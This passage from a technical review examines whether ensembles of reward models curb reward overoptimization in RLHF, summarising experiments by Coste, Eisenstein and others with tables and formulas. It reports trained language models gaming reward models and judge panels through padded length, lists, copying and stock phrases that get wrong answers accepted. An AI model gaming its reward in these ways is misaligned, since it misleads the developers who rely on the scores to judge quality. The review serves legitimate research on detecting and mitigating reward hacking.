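Coste and colleagues borrowed the gold-model design from Gao and colleagues. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the preferred one. In a second version of the dataset, they made 25 percent of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In the main experiment, they trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on the same data, changing only the random seed. They chose not to give each reward model a different sample, as Christiano and colleagues had, because reward models trained on less data are less accurate.

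They first tested best-of-*n*, with *n* as high as 12,500. Nobody would generate that many answers to an ordinary question, and doing it for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They needed large numbers because best-of-*n* moves away from the starting model slowly. Its KL distance is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is only 8.4 for 12,500 answers. Doubling *n* again would add about 0.7.

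At the largest *n*, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30 percent higher than the average for the five individual reward models. With the wrong labels included, the advantage was about 75 percent (the abstract gives "up to 70%"). The minimum and the penalty showed no overoptimization with either dataset. The mean overoptimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong, probably because each reward model had fitted the wrong labels in its own way, leaving large errors that the search could find.

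A percentage gain in a reward model's score is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold model scored an ensemble's answer higher than a single reward model's answer. With 44-million-parameter reward models and wrong labels, the ensemble's answer scored higher in about 58 percent of best-of-*n* comparisons under each of the three rules. The mean was therefore about as good as the other two rules at the largest *n*, even though its score had already started to fall. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensemble's answer scored higher in 72 percent of comparisons under the mean and 74 percent under the penalty.

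The five reward models also behaved differently when used alone, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict which would be safe to optimize. The one with the highest error on that test did not overoptimize, while others with lower errors did. An engineer who kept only the model with the best test result could easily have chosen one that overoptimized. With an ensemble, the engineer doesn't have to know in advance which member is reliable, which is a strong practical argument for using one.

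Ensembles improved on single reward models at all three sizes tested, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and with different amounts of training data. They also helped when 35 percent of the labels were wrong. Ensembles of four usually did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked.

### Reinforcement learning with a small penalty

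In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing disagreement among its members reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. When Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, overoptimization stopped with no notable loss of performance.

With a single reward model and wrong labels, stopping overoptimization required a penalty weight of 0.2. That weight penalizes every change, good or bad, twenty times as heavily as a weight of 0.01, and the final gold score fell considerably. The ensemble let the language model move further from its starting point while still improving. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores required a larger penalty than the other two rules, since its best result with wrong labels came at a weight of 0.1.

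The disagreement penalty seems to have worked by keeping the language model away from answers that some reward models overrated and others did not. When Coste and colleagues trained against the mean with wrong labels, the variance among the five scores grew to about two and a half times its initial level. With the disagreement penalty, it rose by only about 20 percent. When they trained for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, with the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable.

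### What the gold model leaves out

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model rather than people supplied the preferences, so the results cannot reveal that model's own mistakes. Adding wrong labels does not remove this limitation, because wrong labels imitate how often annotators disagree but not the tastes that most annotators share, such as a possible preference for confident answers even when those answers are wrong.

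Sample answers from Coste and colleagues show that a language model can avoid overoptimization and still be wrong. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the model trained by reinforcement learning with one reward model named Seattle-Tacoma International, then repeated over and over that it was a major hub. The model trained with the disagreement penalty gave a shorter and more orderly answer, which is an improvement, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is a short drive south. A language model this small has learned little geography, and a reward model can't reward a correct answer that the language model never produces.

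Coste and colleagues list further limits. They used one dataset and small language models, and they collected all the preferences before training began, whereas many developers keep collecting preferences and update the reward model as the language model changes. When Christiano and colleagues had earlier gathered all their comparisons at the start, a program learning to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help as much when new preferences keep arriving.

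### Cheaper ensembles

Running several reward models takes more compute than running one. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed an ensemble of four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each. It took 4.04 times as long as a single reward model to score a batch of answers, and about four hours to train instead of one. Engineers have therefore looked for ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. Three designs from 2024 each depend on a different assumption about where useful diversity comes from.

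The cheapest design puts several heads on one network. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $h$, called features, and each head multiplies them by its own weights:

$$R_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Fu and Xue credit this method to Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024). The method assumes that the features contain everything the reward models need and that only the weighting is uncertain. If the network gives the same features to a true statement and a false one, every head gives both the same score, and adding heads cannot help. The mean of several heads is itself a head, with weights equal to the average of the $w_i$. Engineers therefore gain little from averaging, and need the minimum or a disagreement penalty to use the differences between heads.

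A low-rank adapter changes more of the network. The engineers freeze a large matrix of pretrained weights, $W$, and train only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If $B$ is 2,048 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 2,048, they contain only about 33,000 numbers together, less than 1 percent as many. Each member of the ensemble has its own corrections throughout the network, so the members can compute different features as well as weight them differently. The assumption is that such small corrections can make the members' errors differ, even though they all share the same frozen weights. Fu and Xue report that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared adapter ensembles with multi-head ensembles and found that the adapters protected better against exploitation. We would expect this if some of the errors come from the features.

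Weight averaging combines several reward models into a single network. Engineers train the models, average each parameter across them, and use only the result. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed this method under the name WARM. Scoring takes no more compute than with one reward model, but the combined network gives only one score, so engineers can't penalize disagreement between models or take the lowest score.

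Averaging models' weights can give a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose one tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 1, and another multiplies it by −2 and then by −1. Both output twice the input, but a network with their average weights outputs zero. Engineers avoid this problem by starting all the reward models from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close together. Even with similar weights, the models' errors must differ enough for the average to improve on them.

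Fu and Xue copy parts of one network into eight parallel "experts," train these on preference data, and then merge them into a single network. They state a similar condition for this method, that merging may reduce random error if the experts' errors are diverse enough and the parameters can be averaged. The merged network was as fast as an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, its better versions generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or a four-member ensemble under any of the three rules.

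They trained the reward models on human preferences, so their comparison of the rules usefully adds to the one by Coste and colleagues. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, the ensemble raised accuracy from 44.6 percent to about 55 percent, but the single reward model was worse than chance and so was easy to beat. A language model then compared the final answers in pairs. Answers from training with the mean beat those from training with one version of the merged network, winning 17 percent of comparisons, losing 12 percent and tying the rest. Answers from training with the minimum or the disagreement penalty lost to the same version. The mean had been the weakest rule when a quarter of a gold model's labels were wrong, so the best rule seems to depend on the data.

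### Comparisons with other remedies

Since 2025, researchers have usually compared new methods against ensembles as one of several established remedies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that ensembles protect effectively. It divides the remedies into those that make reward models more robust and those that limit how the language model can change, and describes the two kinds as complementary. Combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty uses both.

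*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that ensembles gave less protection. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against reward models of three sizes and compared several remedies, including four-member ensembles that used either the minimum score or the disagreement penalty. Overoptimization still occurred with most of the remedies, including the ensembles. They tested the KL penalty separately from the ensembles, so their results may not contradict those of Coste and colleagues, who had to combine ensembles with a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization completely.

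Dai and colleagues trace the problem to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They trained the reward model both to score its training answers and to predict their next word, which let them detect wording that those answers would not contain. The reward model agreed with the gold model in 76 percent of comparisons between answers with familiar wording, but in only 58 percent when the wording was unfamiliar. Unfamiliar answers became more common as reinforcement learning went on. Their remedy gives any unfamiliar word the lowest possible value, and it kept the gold score rising. They suspect that ensembles fail on unfamiliar answers because all the members may overrate them together. Real examples of exploitation illustrate this problem better than gold-model experiments do.

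The largest recent set of comparisons is less favorable still. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a three-member ensemble with a disagreement penalty on summarizing posts and following instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model preferred to a reference answer:

| Task and language model | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble | Ono and colleagues' method |
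|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On instructions, training with a single reward model made the language model worse than it was before training. The ensemble prevented this damage but produced hardly any improvement. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model every time, and with the smallest language model it did worse than no training.

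A defender of ensembles could fairly object that Ono and colleagues did not test the best version. They used three members, although Coste and colleagues had found that four worked clearly better than three. They also subtracted the standard deviation of the scores instead of the variance, and four of their six ensemble results come from a single run. In the main comparison, each member was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. But size does not explain the worst result, because three full-sized members scored only 5.9 percent on the same task.

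The method that Ono and colleagues propose is related to an ensemble, although it uses only one reward model. In their form of reinforcement learning, the language model writes eight answers to a prompt, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. The reward model does harm when it puts a bad answer above the average. They therefore calculate how far the weights of the reward model's head would have to change before an answer crossed the average:

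$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group's average, $h_j$ denotes the answer's features, and $\bar h$ denotes the group's average features. An answer with a small $\Delta_j$ is above or below the average only because of the exact weights the head learned, so it gets less influence on training, or even the opposite influence. For an answer above the average, this amounts to using the lowest relative score that any head within a certain distance of the learned one would give it. This applies the minimum rule to infinitely many slightly different heads without training them. The heads all use the same features, so the method should miss the same errors as a multi-head ensemble.

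Ensembles may also lose much of their potential benefit when all their reward models come from one pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which four language models from different developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log probability they gave to the answer "Yes." It was smoother than the reward from a single judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. However, one of the judges was the model being trained, and the researchers averaged the scores, so the test doesn't show whether taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement would have prevented the decline.

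## The case that reward models with a common base share errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suspected that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base model are too alike to correct each other's mistakes well. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this a year later by pretraining several base models themselves. Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards. Nobody seems to have repeated the second study on newer models, which would require pretraining each one several times, so the recent evidence is less direct.

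### Disagreement as a guide to error

Gleave and Irving wanted to reduce the time people spend labeling. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years. If the members of an ensemble disagree about which of two summaries is better, a human label for that pair should be more useful for training them than a label for a pair they agree on.

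They fine-tuned every member from the same small language model on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Each member started with its own random scoring layer and trained on its own random half of the labeled comparisons. In the main test, a program repeatedly drew 16 pairs from a pool of about 93,000 and chose one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. Three selection rules, including choosing the pair the members disagreed on most, worked no better than choosing at random.

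This could have happened because disagreement predicted error poorly, because the rule used a good predictor badly, or because all the pairs were about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its error on that pair. The rank correlation between the two was .25 for an ensemble of three and peaked at .36 for an ensemble of 42, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13 percent of the variation in its error.

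Gleave and Irving attributed their ensembles' poor results to the common base. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps a model close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members close to one another. The reward models that Christiano and colleagues used for robots and Atari games had instead started from random weights, and choosing by disagreement had helped in about three quarters of those tasks. However, every ensemble in Gleave and Irving's study had a common base, so they had no ensemble without one for comparison. They also studied only one task, in which random choice may be hard to beat. The correlation between disagreement and error rose with the number of members, and they thought thousands of members might be enough.

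In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared image-classifier ensembles built from one pretrained base with ensembles built from several. Average accuracy over 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each was 70.6 percent for a single network, 74.9 percent for an ensemble fine-tuned from one base with different random seeds, and 76.5 percent for an ensemble whose bases came from separate pretraining runs. Separate pretraining helped, but most of the improvement over a single network came without it.

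In one explanation, training is like walking downhill across a landscape where height represents error, and networks fine-tuned from one base all start in the same valley and stay there. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, found that networks trained hard enough to leave the valley lost the benefits of pretraining and made worse ensembles, so training harder is not an easy solution to shared errors.

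### Five bases, each fine-tuned five times

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times for each of three tasks, producing 225 reward models.

Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. The third was to judge whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article, and its reward models learned from individually labeled examples instead of comparisons.

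On held-out comparisons like those in the training data, the reward models were nearly interchangeable. The 25 largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The differences appeared when each reward model chose the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice:

| Average score for the chosen summary | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
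| From the reward model that chose it | 1.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| From reward models with the same base | 1.91 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| From reward models with other bases | 1.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The reward model that made the choice naturally scored it highest, since it had partly selected for its own errors. Reward models with the same base also scored the choice well above those with other bases. We can describe this by adding a term to the error model from the first section:

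$$s_{ij} = q + c + b_i + e_{ij}$$

$s_{ij}$ is the score from the $j$th reward model built on base $i$. The new term, $b_i$, is the error common to all reward models with that base, $c$ is the error that all 25 share, and $e_{ij}$ is the reward model's own error. The drop from the first row of the table to the second estimates $e_{ij}$ for the chosen summary, and the drop from the second to the third estimates $b_i$. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the two drops are 0.25 and 0.28, so the base accounts for 53 percent of the overrating that the comparison can measure. At the two smaller sizes, it accounts for more than 70 percent. The comparison cannot measure $c$, because $c$ raises all three rows equally.

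By the same calculation, the base accounts for 64 percent of the overrating of the assistant's replies, with the best of 32, at the smallest size, 52 percent at the middle size and 41 percent at the largest. The base's share fell with size on both tasks. It may be smaller still in today's much larger models, but three sizes of one old architecture are too little evidence to extrapolate from.

Separately pretrained members make a better ensemble because averaging their scores removes more of one member's overrating. Suppose a summary selected using one 3-billion-parameter reward model gets a score of 2.88 from that model. If we average this score with those of four other models that have the same base, the average is 2.68. If the other four have different bases, the average is 2.46, which removes about twice as much of the overrating.

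A common check for overoptimization can miss errors that reward models share. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split a set of preferences in two, trained a reward model on each part, optimized a language model against one and measured the result with the other. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the bases of both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so the check may have understated overoptimization. With the 3-billion-parameter summary models, a reward model with the same base would find less than half of the overrating that one with a different base would find.

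*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that ensembles work if their members are independent draws from one distribution, and it gives different training runs as an example. Runs that start from the same base are independent only after pretraining, so averaging them does not remove $b_i$ or $c$.

### How much separate pretraining helped

Eisenstein and colleagues next compared ensembles of five. A larger T5 reward model acted as judge, and the win rate is the percentage of prompts on which it scored the chosen answer above an answer from the starting language model. These are the win rates for best-of-64 on summaries and best-of-32 on replies, with the ensembles using the mean:

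| Task and size | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Replies, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Replies, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Replies, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row. Fine-tune ensembles achieved about 40 percent of the pretrain ensembles' improvement on summaries and between 50 and 70 percent on replies.

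Pretraining five models is expensive, though, and engineers could spend the money on one larger model instead. On summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model did as well as a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, which together have more parameters. On replies, the ensemble was 1.3 points better. Separate pretraining is therefore easier to justify when engineers can get several suitable base models without paying to pretrain them.

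The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, to choose between answers. PaLM 2 also preferred answers chosen by ensembles of the largest reward models to those chosen by single reward models. On summaries it significantly favored pretrain ensembles over fine-tune ensembles, but on replies the difference was not significant.

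### Reinforcement learning and falling agreement

Reinforcement learning moves a language model much further from its starting point than best-of-64 does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate language models with different weights on the KL penalty. These are the T5 judge's average scores for Reddit summaries at the two lowest weights, with the ensembles again using the mean:

| Reward model size and penalty weight | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
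|---|---|---|---|
| 220M, weight 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220M, weight 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M, weight 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770M, weight 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B, weight 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3B, weight 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, lowering the penalty made the summaries worse in all three cases. With the middle size, it improved only the pretrain ensemble's summaries. With the largest, it improved the summaries in all three cases, and the two kinds of ensemble tied. That tie depends on how the scores are combined, because with the median the pretrain ensemble led by 2.43 to 2.21. More of the training runs overoptimized when the judge was PaLM 2 instead of T5.

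Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against a single reward model and sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps. They measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the five summaries. Agreement fell as training went on, most when the KL penalty was low, and it was lower for pairs with different base models than for pairs with the same one.

Agreement fell because the language model was learning to write summaries that one reward model scored highly, and some of those scores were errors specific to that reward model. The preference data contained few such summaries, so training on it had done little to make the reward models score them alike. Training the language model may also have made the five summaries for each post more similar in quality. Errors would then decide more of the ranking, as they did for the bank branches whose true spread had narrowed.

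Falling agreement among reward models helps an ensemble, because a summary that exploits one model's mistake gets ordinary scores from the others. But a language model trained on the ensemble's reward gains most from answers that all the members overrate.

### Exploits that no ensemble stopped

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such answers by comparing the output of trained language models with the human preference data. They used 770-million-parameter reward models and pretrain ensembles, the more diverse kind, and found five changes that the ensembles did not prevent:

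| Task | Change after training with the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Assistant's replies | Lists rose to about 50 percent of replies, from about 8 percent in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest passage copied from the post doubled |
| News summaries, trained for consistency | Length fell sharply |
| News summaries, trained for consistency | Fewer summaries included figures |

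The preference data gave little support for these changes. Lists were about as common among the replies people rejected as among those they preferred. People preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries with slightly more copying, and training turned these small preferences into large changes. A news summary can easily avoid contradicting the article by saying less. All the reward models rewarded this, which probably explains why ensembles helped little on that task and why separate pretraining made hardly any difference.

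Reddit summaries became longer and news summaries became shorter, although the reward models for both tasks started from the same five bases. Whether the exploit lengthened or shortened summaries therefore depended on what the reward models were trained to judge. Using different bases cannot remove an error that comes from the labels or from a shortcut that the task makes easy.

Eisenstein and colleagues did not ask people whether the longer summaries or the lists were worse. They treated the changes as exploits because the output had moved so far from anything in the preference data, but some users may like lists. Only three of the five reward models raised the share of lists to about 50 percent when used alone, so the ensemble's members may not all have rewarded lists to the same degree.

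The summaries that doubled in length also point to a possible problem with the judge. They came from training with a pretrain ensemble at a penalty weight of 0.01, and the T5 judge rated them an improvement, with a score of 2.04, the best result at that size. Either the longer summaries really were better, or the judge overrated length as the ensemble did.

### Extrapolating in the same direction

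Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the surviving exploits to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Reward models trained on the same examples tend to give conflicting results in close cases, where small differences between the models change the outcome. But they can all give confident scores to an answer unlike any in their training data, because each extrapolates the pattern it learned in the same direction.

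Suppose the summaries in the training data have 20 to 40 words, and the longer ones are usually better. Five reward models learn to give between 0.09 and 0.11 points per word. For a good 40-word summary, their scores run from 3.6 to 4.4, which is reasonable. For a rambling 100-word summary, they run from 9 to 11. These scores are further apart, but even the lowest is more than twice the highest score for the good summary, so the bad summary would win under the minimum rule as well as under the mean.

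A disagreement penalty would have to be very large to work here, and it would then reject many good answers too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest looking for methods that measure how far an answer is from the preference data. Dai and colleagues take this approach by penalizing wording unlike the reward model's training answers.

### Synthetic and human preferences

Coste and colleagues used preferences from a gold model, and their fine-tune ensembles stopped overoptimization almost completely. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, and even their pretrain ensembles did not stop it as fully. Both found that ensembles were better than single reward models, so they disagree only about how much protection an ensemble gives.

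The source of the preferences probably explains part of the difference. An experiment judged by the gold model cannot reveal that model's mistakes, such as a bias toward long answers. Human labels can contain similar biases, but a judge that was not trained on those labels can detect when the language model's answers exaggerate them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization than the T5 evaluation, as we would expect if the T5 judge had learned some of the same biases.

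The experiments also differed in how they measured progress. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate language model for each penalty weight, roughly until it stopped changing, which gives it more time to learn exploits. They also read the answers, which revealed the doubled summaries that a score alone would not have shown.

The results of Coste and colleagues don't count against the narrower claim that a common base causes shared errors, because all their ensembles had a common base. They show that fine-tuning alone can create useful differences. The reward models' own errors were also a substantial part of the overrating in the scores for chosen summaries. The evidence from Eisenstein and colleagues is more relevant to the errors that remain under human preferences, because it includes real examples.

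### Newer reward models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom," while those built on Google's Gemma models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends." The base models showed the same leanings before they were trained as reward models.

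The ten reward models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. About 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset greatly reduced it. But reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after that much training.

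Five reward models fine-tuned from Llama would probably all share its leaning, and adding one built on Gemma would expose the difference. The study did not test this or optimize a language model against any of the reward models. A question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so the study shows that reward models with a common base share preferences, which may or may not be errors.

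A preference for the base model's own writing is easier to call an error. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, compares how they rank answers from different language models. Reward models ranked answers from their own base slightly higher than other reward models did, regardless of which preference data they had trained on. So if engineers train a language model against an ensemble built on that same model, every member may slightly favor the language model's existing style.

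Other evidence points to the preference data as a source of shared error. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how a reward model's choice changes when different opening text accompanies the same response. The base models had different preferences before reward training but similar ones afterward. An ensemble with several bases would give little protection against this bias if all its members learned from the same comparisons.

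The preferences behind the 2023 exploits also persist. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that newer reward models and language models used as judges preferred structured answers, a category that includes lists, 89.5 percent of the time and wordy answers 60.1 percent of the time. The paper also looked for the source of such biases in the training data of widely used reward models. If the biases come from that data, engineers could reduce them by correcting it, but reward models trained on the same data from separately pretrained bases would all learn them.

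No study has yet directly compared ensembles built on one base model with ensembles built on several, at least for current models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested ensembles drawn from three model families, but both of its two-member ensembles came from the same family, so it could not make this comparison. In a separate test on school mathematics problems with known answers, ensembles of five chose a correct solution from 32 candidates 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. The language model that wrote the candidates solved only about 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so this estimate may not hold for stronger models.

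*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found that a language model could exploit a panel of four judges even though they came from different developers and had different bases. With a single judge, the model had learned to repeat its final answer and declare it the only logical conclusion. With the four judges, it again learned stock phrases that led most of them to accept wrong answers. In another run, the researchers gave a single judge the correct answers to 1 percent of the training problems, and accuracy fell only slightly during long training.

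## Whether errors must be uncorrelated for several measures to protect

Reward models built on one pretrained model share some of their errors, yet ensembles of them often chose better answers than a single reward model did. Several measures can therefore help even when their errors are correlated. They help less as the correlation rises, and a short formula describes how much less. The formula is less reliable when a measure occasionally makes an enormous error or when an optimizer selects for errors. In these cases, even measures with uncorrelated errors can fail.

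### How correlation limits an average

Suppose $m$ judges score the same answers, and let $u_i = c + e_i$ be the whole error of judge $i$, with the shared and own parts together. Assume that every judge's error has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have the same correlation, $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and, counting each pair in both orders, $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ to get the average divides its variance by $m^2$:

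$$\text{Var}(\bar u) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{(m-1)\rho}{m}\right)$$

As $m$ grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. If the judges' own errors are independent of each other and of $c$, then $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shared error. The correlation $\rho$ is therefore the fraction of each judge's error variance that comes from the shared error.

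The effective number of measures is how many independent judges would give an average with the same variance. An average of $m_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m_{\text{eff}}$, and setting this equal to the formula above gives

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation of errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
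| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| .2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| .5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| .9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of .5, no panel, however large, is worth more than two independent judges. Reducing the correlation to .2 helps a panel of five more than adding any number of judges whose errors are correlated at .5. Survey statisticians divide the number of judges by a factor called the design effect to get the equivalent number of independent judges. Researchers recently used it to calculate how many independent votes a panel of nine language-model judges provides.

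Negatively correlated errors protect better than uncorrelated ones. If one judge overrates long answers by exactly as much as another underrates them, their errors correlate −1 and their average score has no error from length. With $m$ judges, perfect cancellation requires a correlation of $-1/(m-1)$, which is −.25 for five judges.

The formula also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. Suppose two judges have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4. Their average has an error variance of 1.25, so it is less accurate than the better judge alone. Giving the better judge 80 percent of the weight reduces the variance to 0.80, but choosing that weight requires knowing how accurate each judge is.

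### Choosing the best of 100 answers

A reward model's errors matter mainly when somebody selects answers by its scores. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers whose true quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Several reward models score each answer. Each model's error is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to quality. We keep the answer with the highest average score.

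The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so a perfect judge would choose an answer with a quality of 2.51. If the average score has an error variance of $v$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+v}$, and the winning score is about $2.51\sqrt{1+v}$. A fraction $1/(1+v)$ of this is real quality and the rest is overstatement, the amount by which the score exceeds the quality:

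$$\text{quality} = \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+v}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{2.51\,v}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

| Judges | Error variance $v$ | Quality of the chosen answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, correlation 0 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| Five, correlation .5 | 0.60 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited, correlation .5 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| Five, correlation .9 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 1.66 |

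A single judge's errors lower quality by 0.73 points compared with a perfect judge. Five judges recover 70 percent of that loss if their errors are independent, 28 percent if the errors have a correlation of .5, and only 5 percent if the correlation is .9. Errors therefore don't have to be uncorrelated for an ensemble to help, but correlation shrinks the benefit, and at .9 few engineers would think it worth five times the compute.

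Using several judges reduces overstatement more than it improves quality. At a correlation of .5, five judges reduce overstatement by a third but raise quality by only 12 percent. An engineer who tracks how far the scores exceed some trusted measure may therefore overestimate how much the answers have improved.

Real answers and reward models are more complicated, but the model may not be far off. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint, conclude that optimizing against a reward model is much like picking from a series of independent, normally distributed values with noisy information about which is larger. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The improvement in gold score roughly followed

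$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL distance the language model may move. The fit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

Under the formula, the amount of data limits improvement, and optimizing past that limit gains nothing. The limit rises slowly with more data: going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 35 percent. In the mathematical model, the limit applies to every method of using the comparisons, so an ensemble trained on the same comparisons could not exceed it either. But the model assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about quality. Real reward models also have knowledge from pretraining, and using several different base models could add to that knowledge.

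### When stronger selection makes answers worse

In the best-of-100 model, choosing from more answers always helps. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the average quality of the single judge's choice from 1.77 to 2.72. Raising the correlation between judges reduces the fraction of the winning score that reflects true quality, but never makes it negative. Independent, normally distributed errors therefore cannot explain the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed.

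If everything stays normally distributed, errors that correlate with quality would not produce the curve that rises and then falls either. Expected quality would be a straight-line function of the score, so selection would either always help or always hurt. For quality to rise and then fall, its relationship to the score must change as the search becomes stronger.

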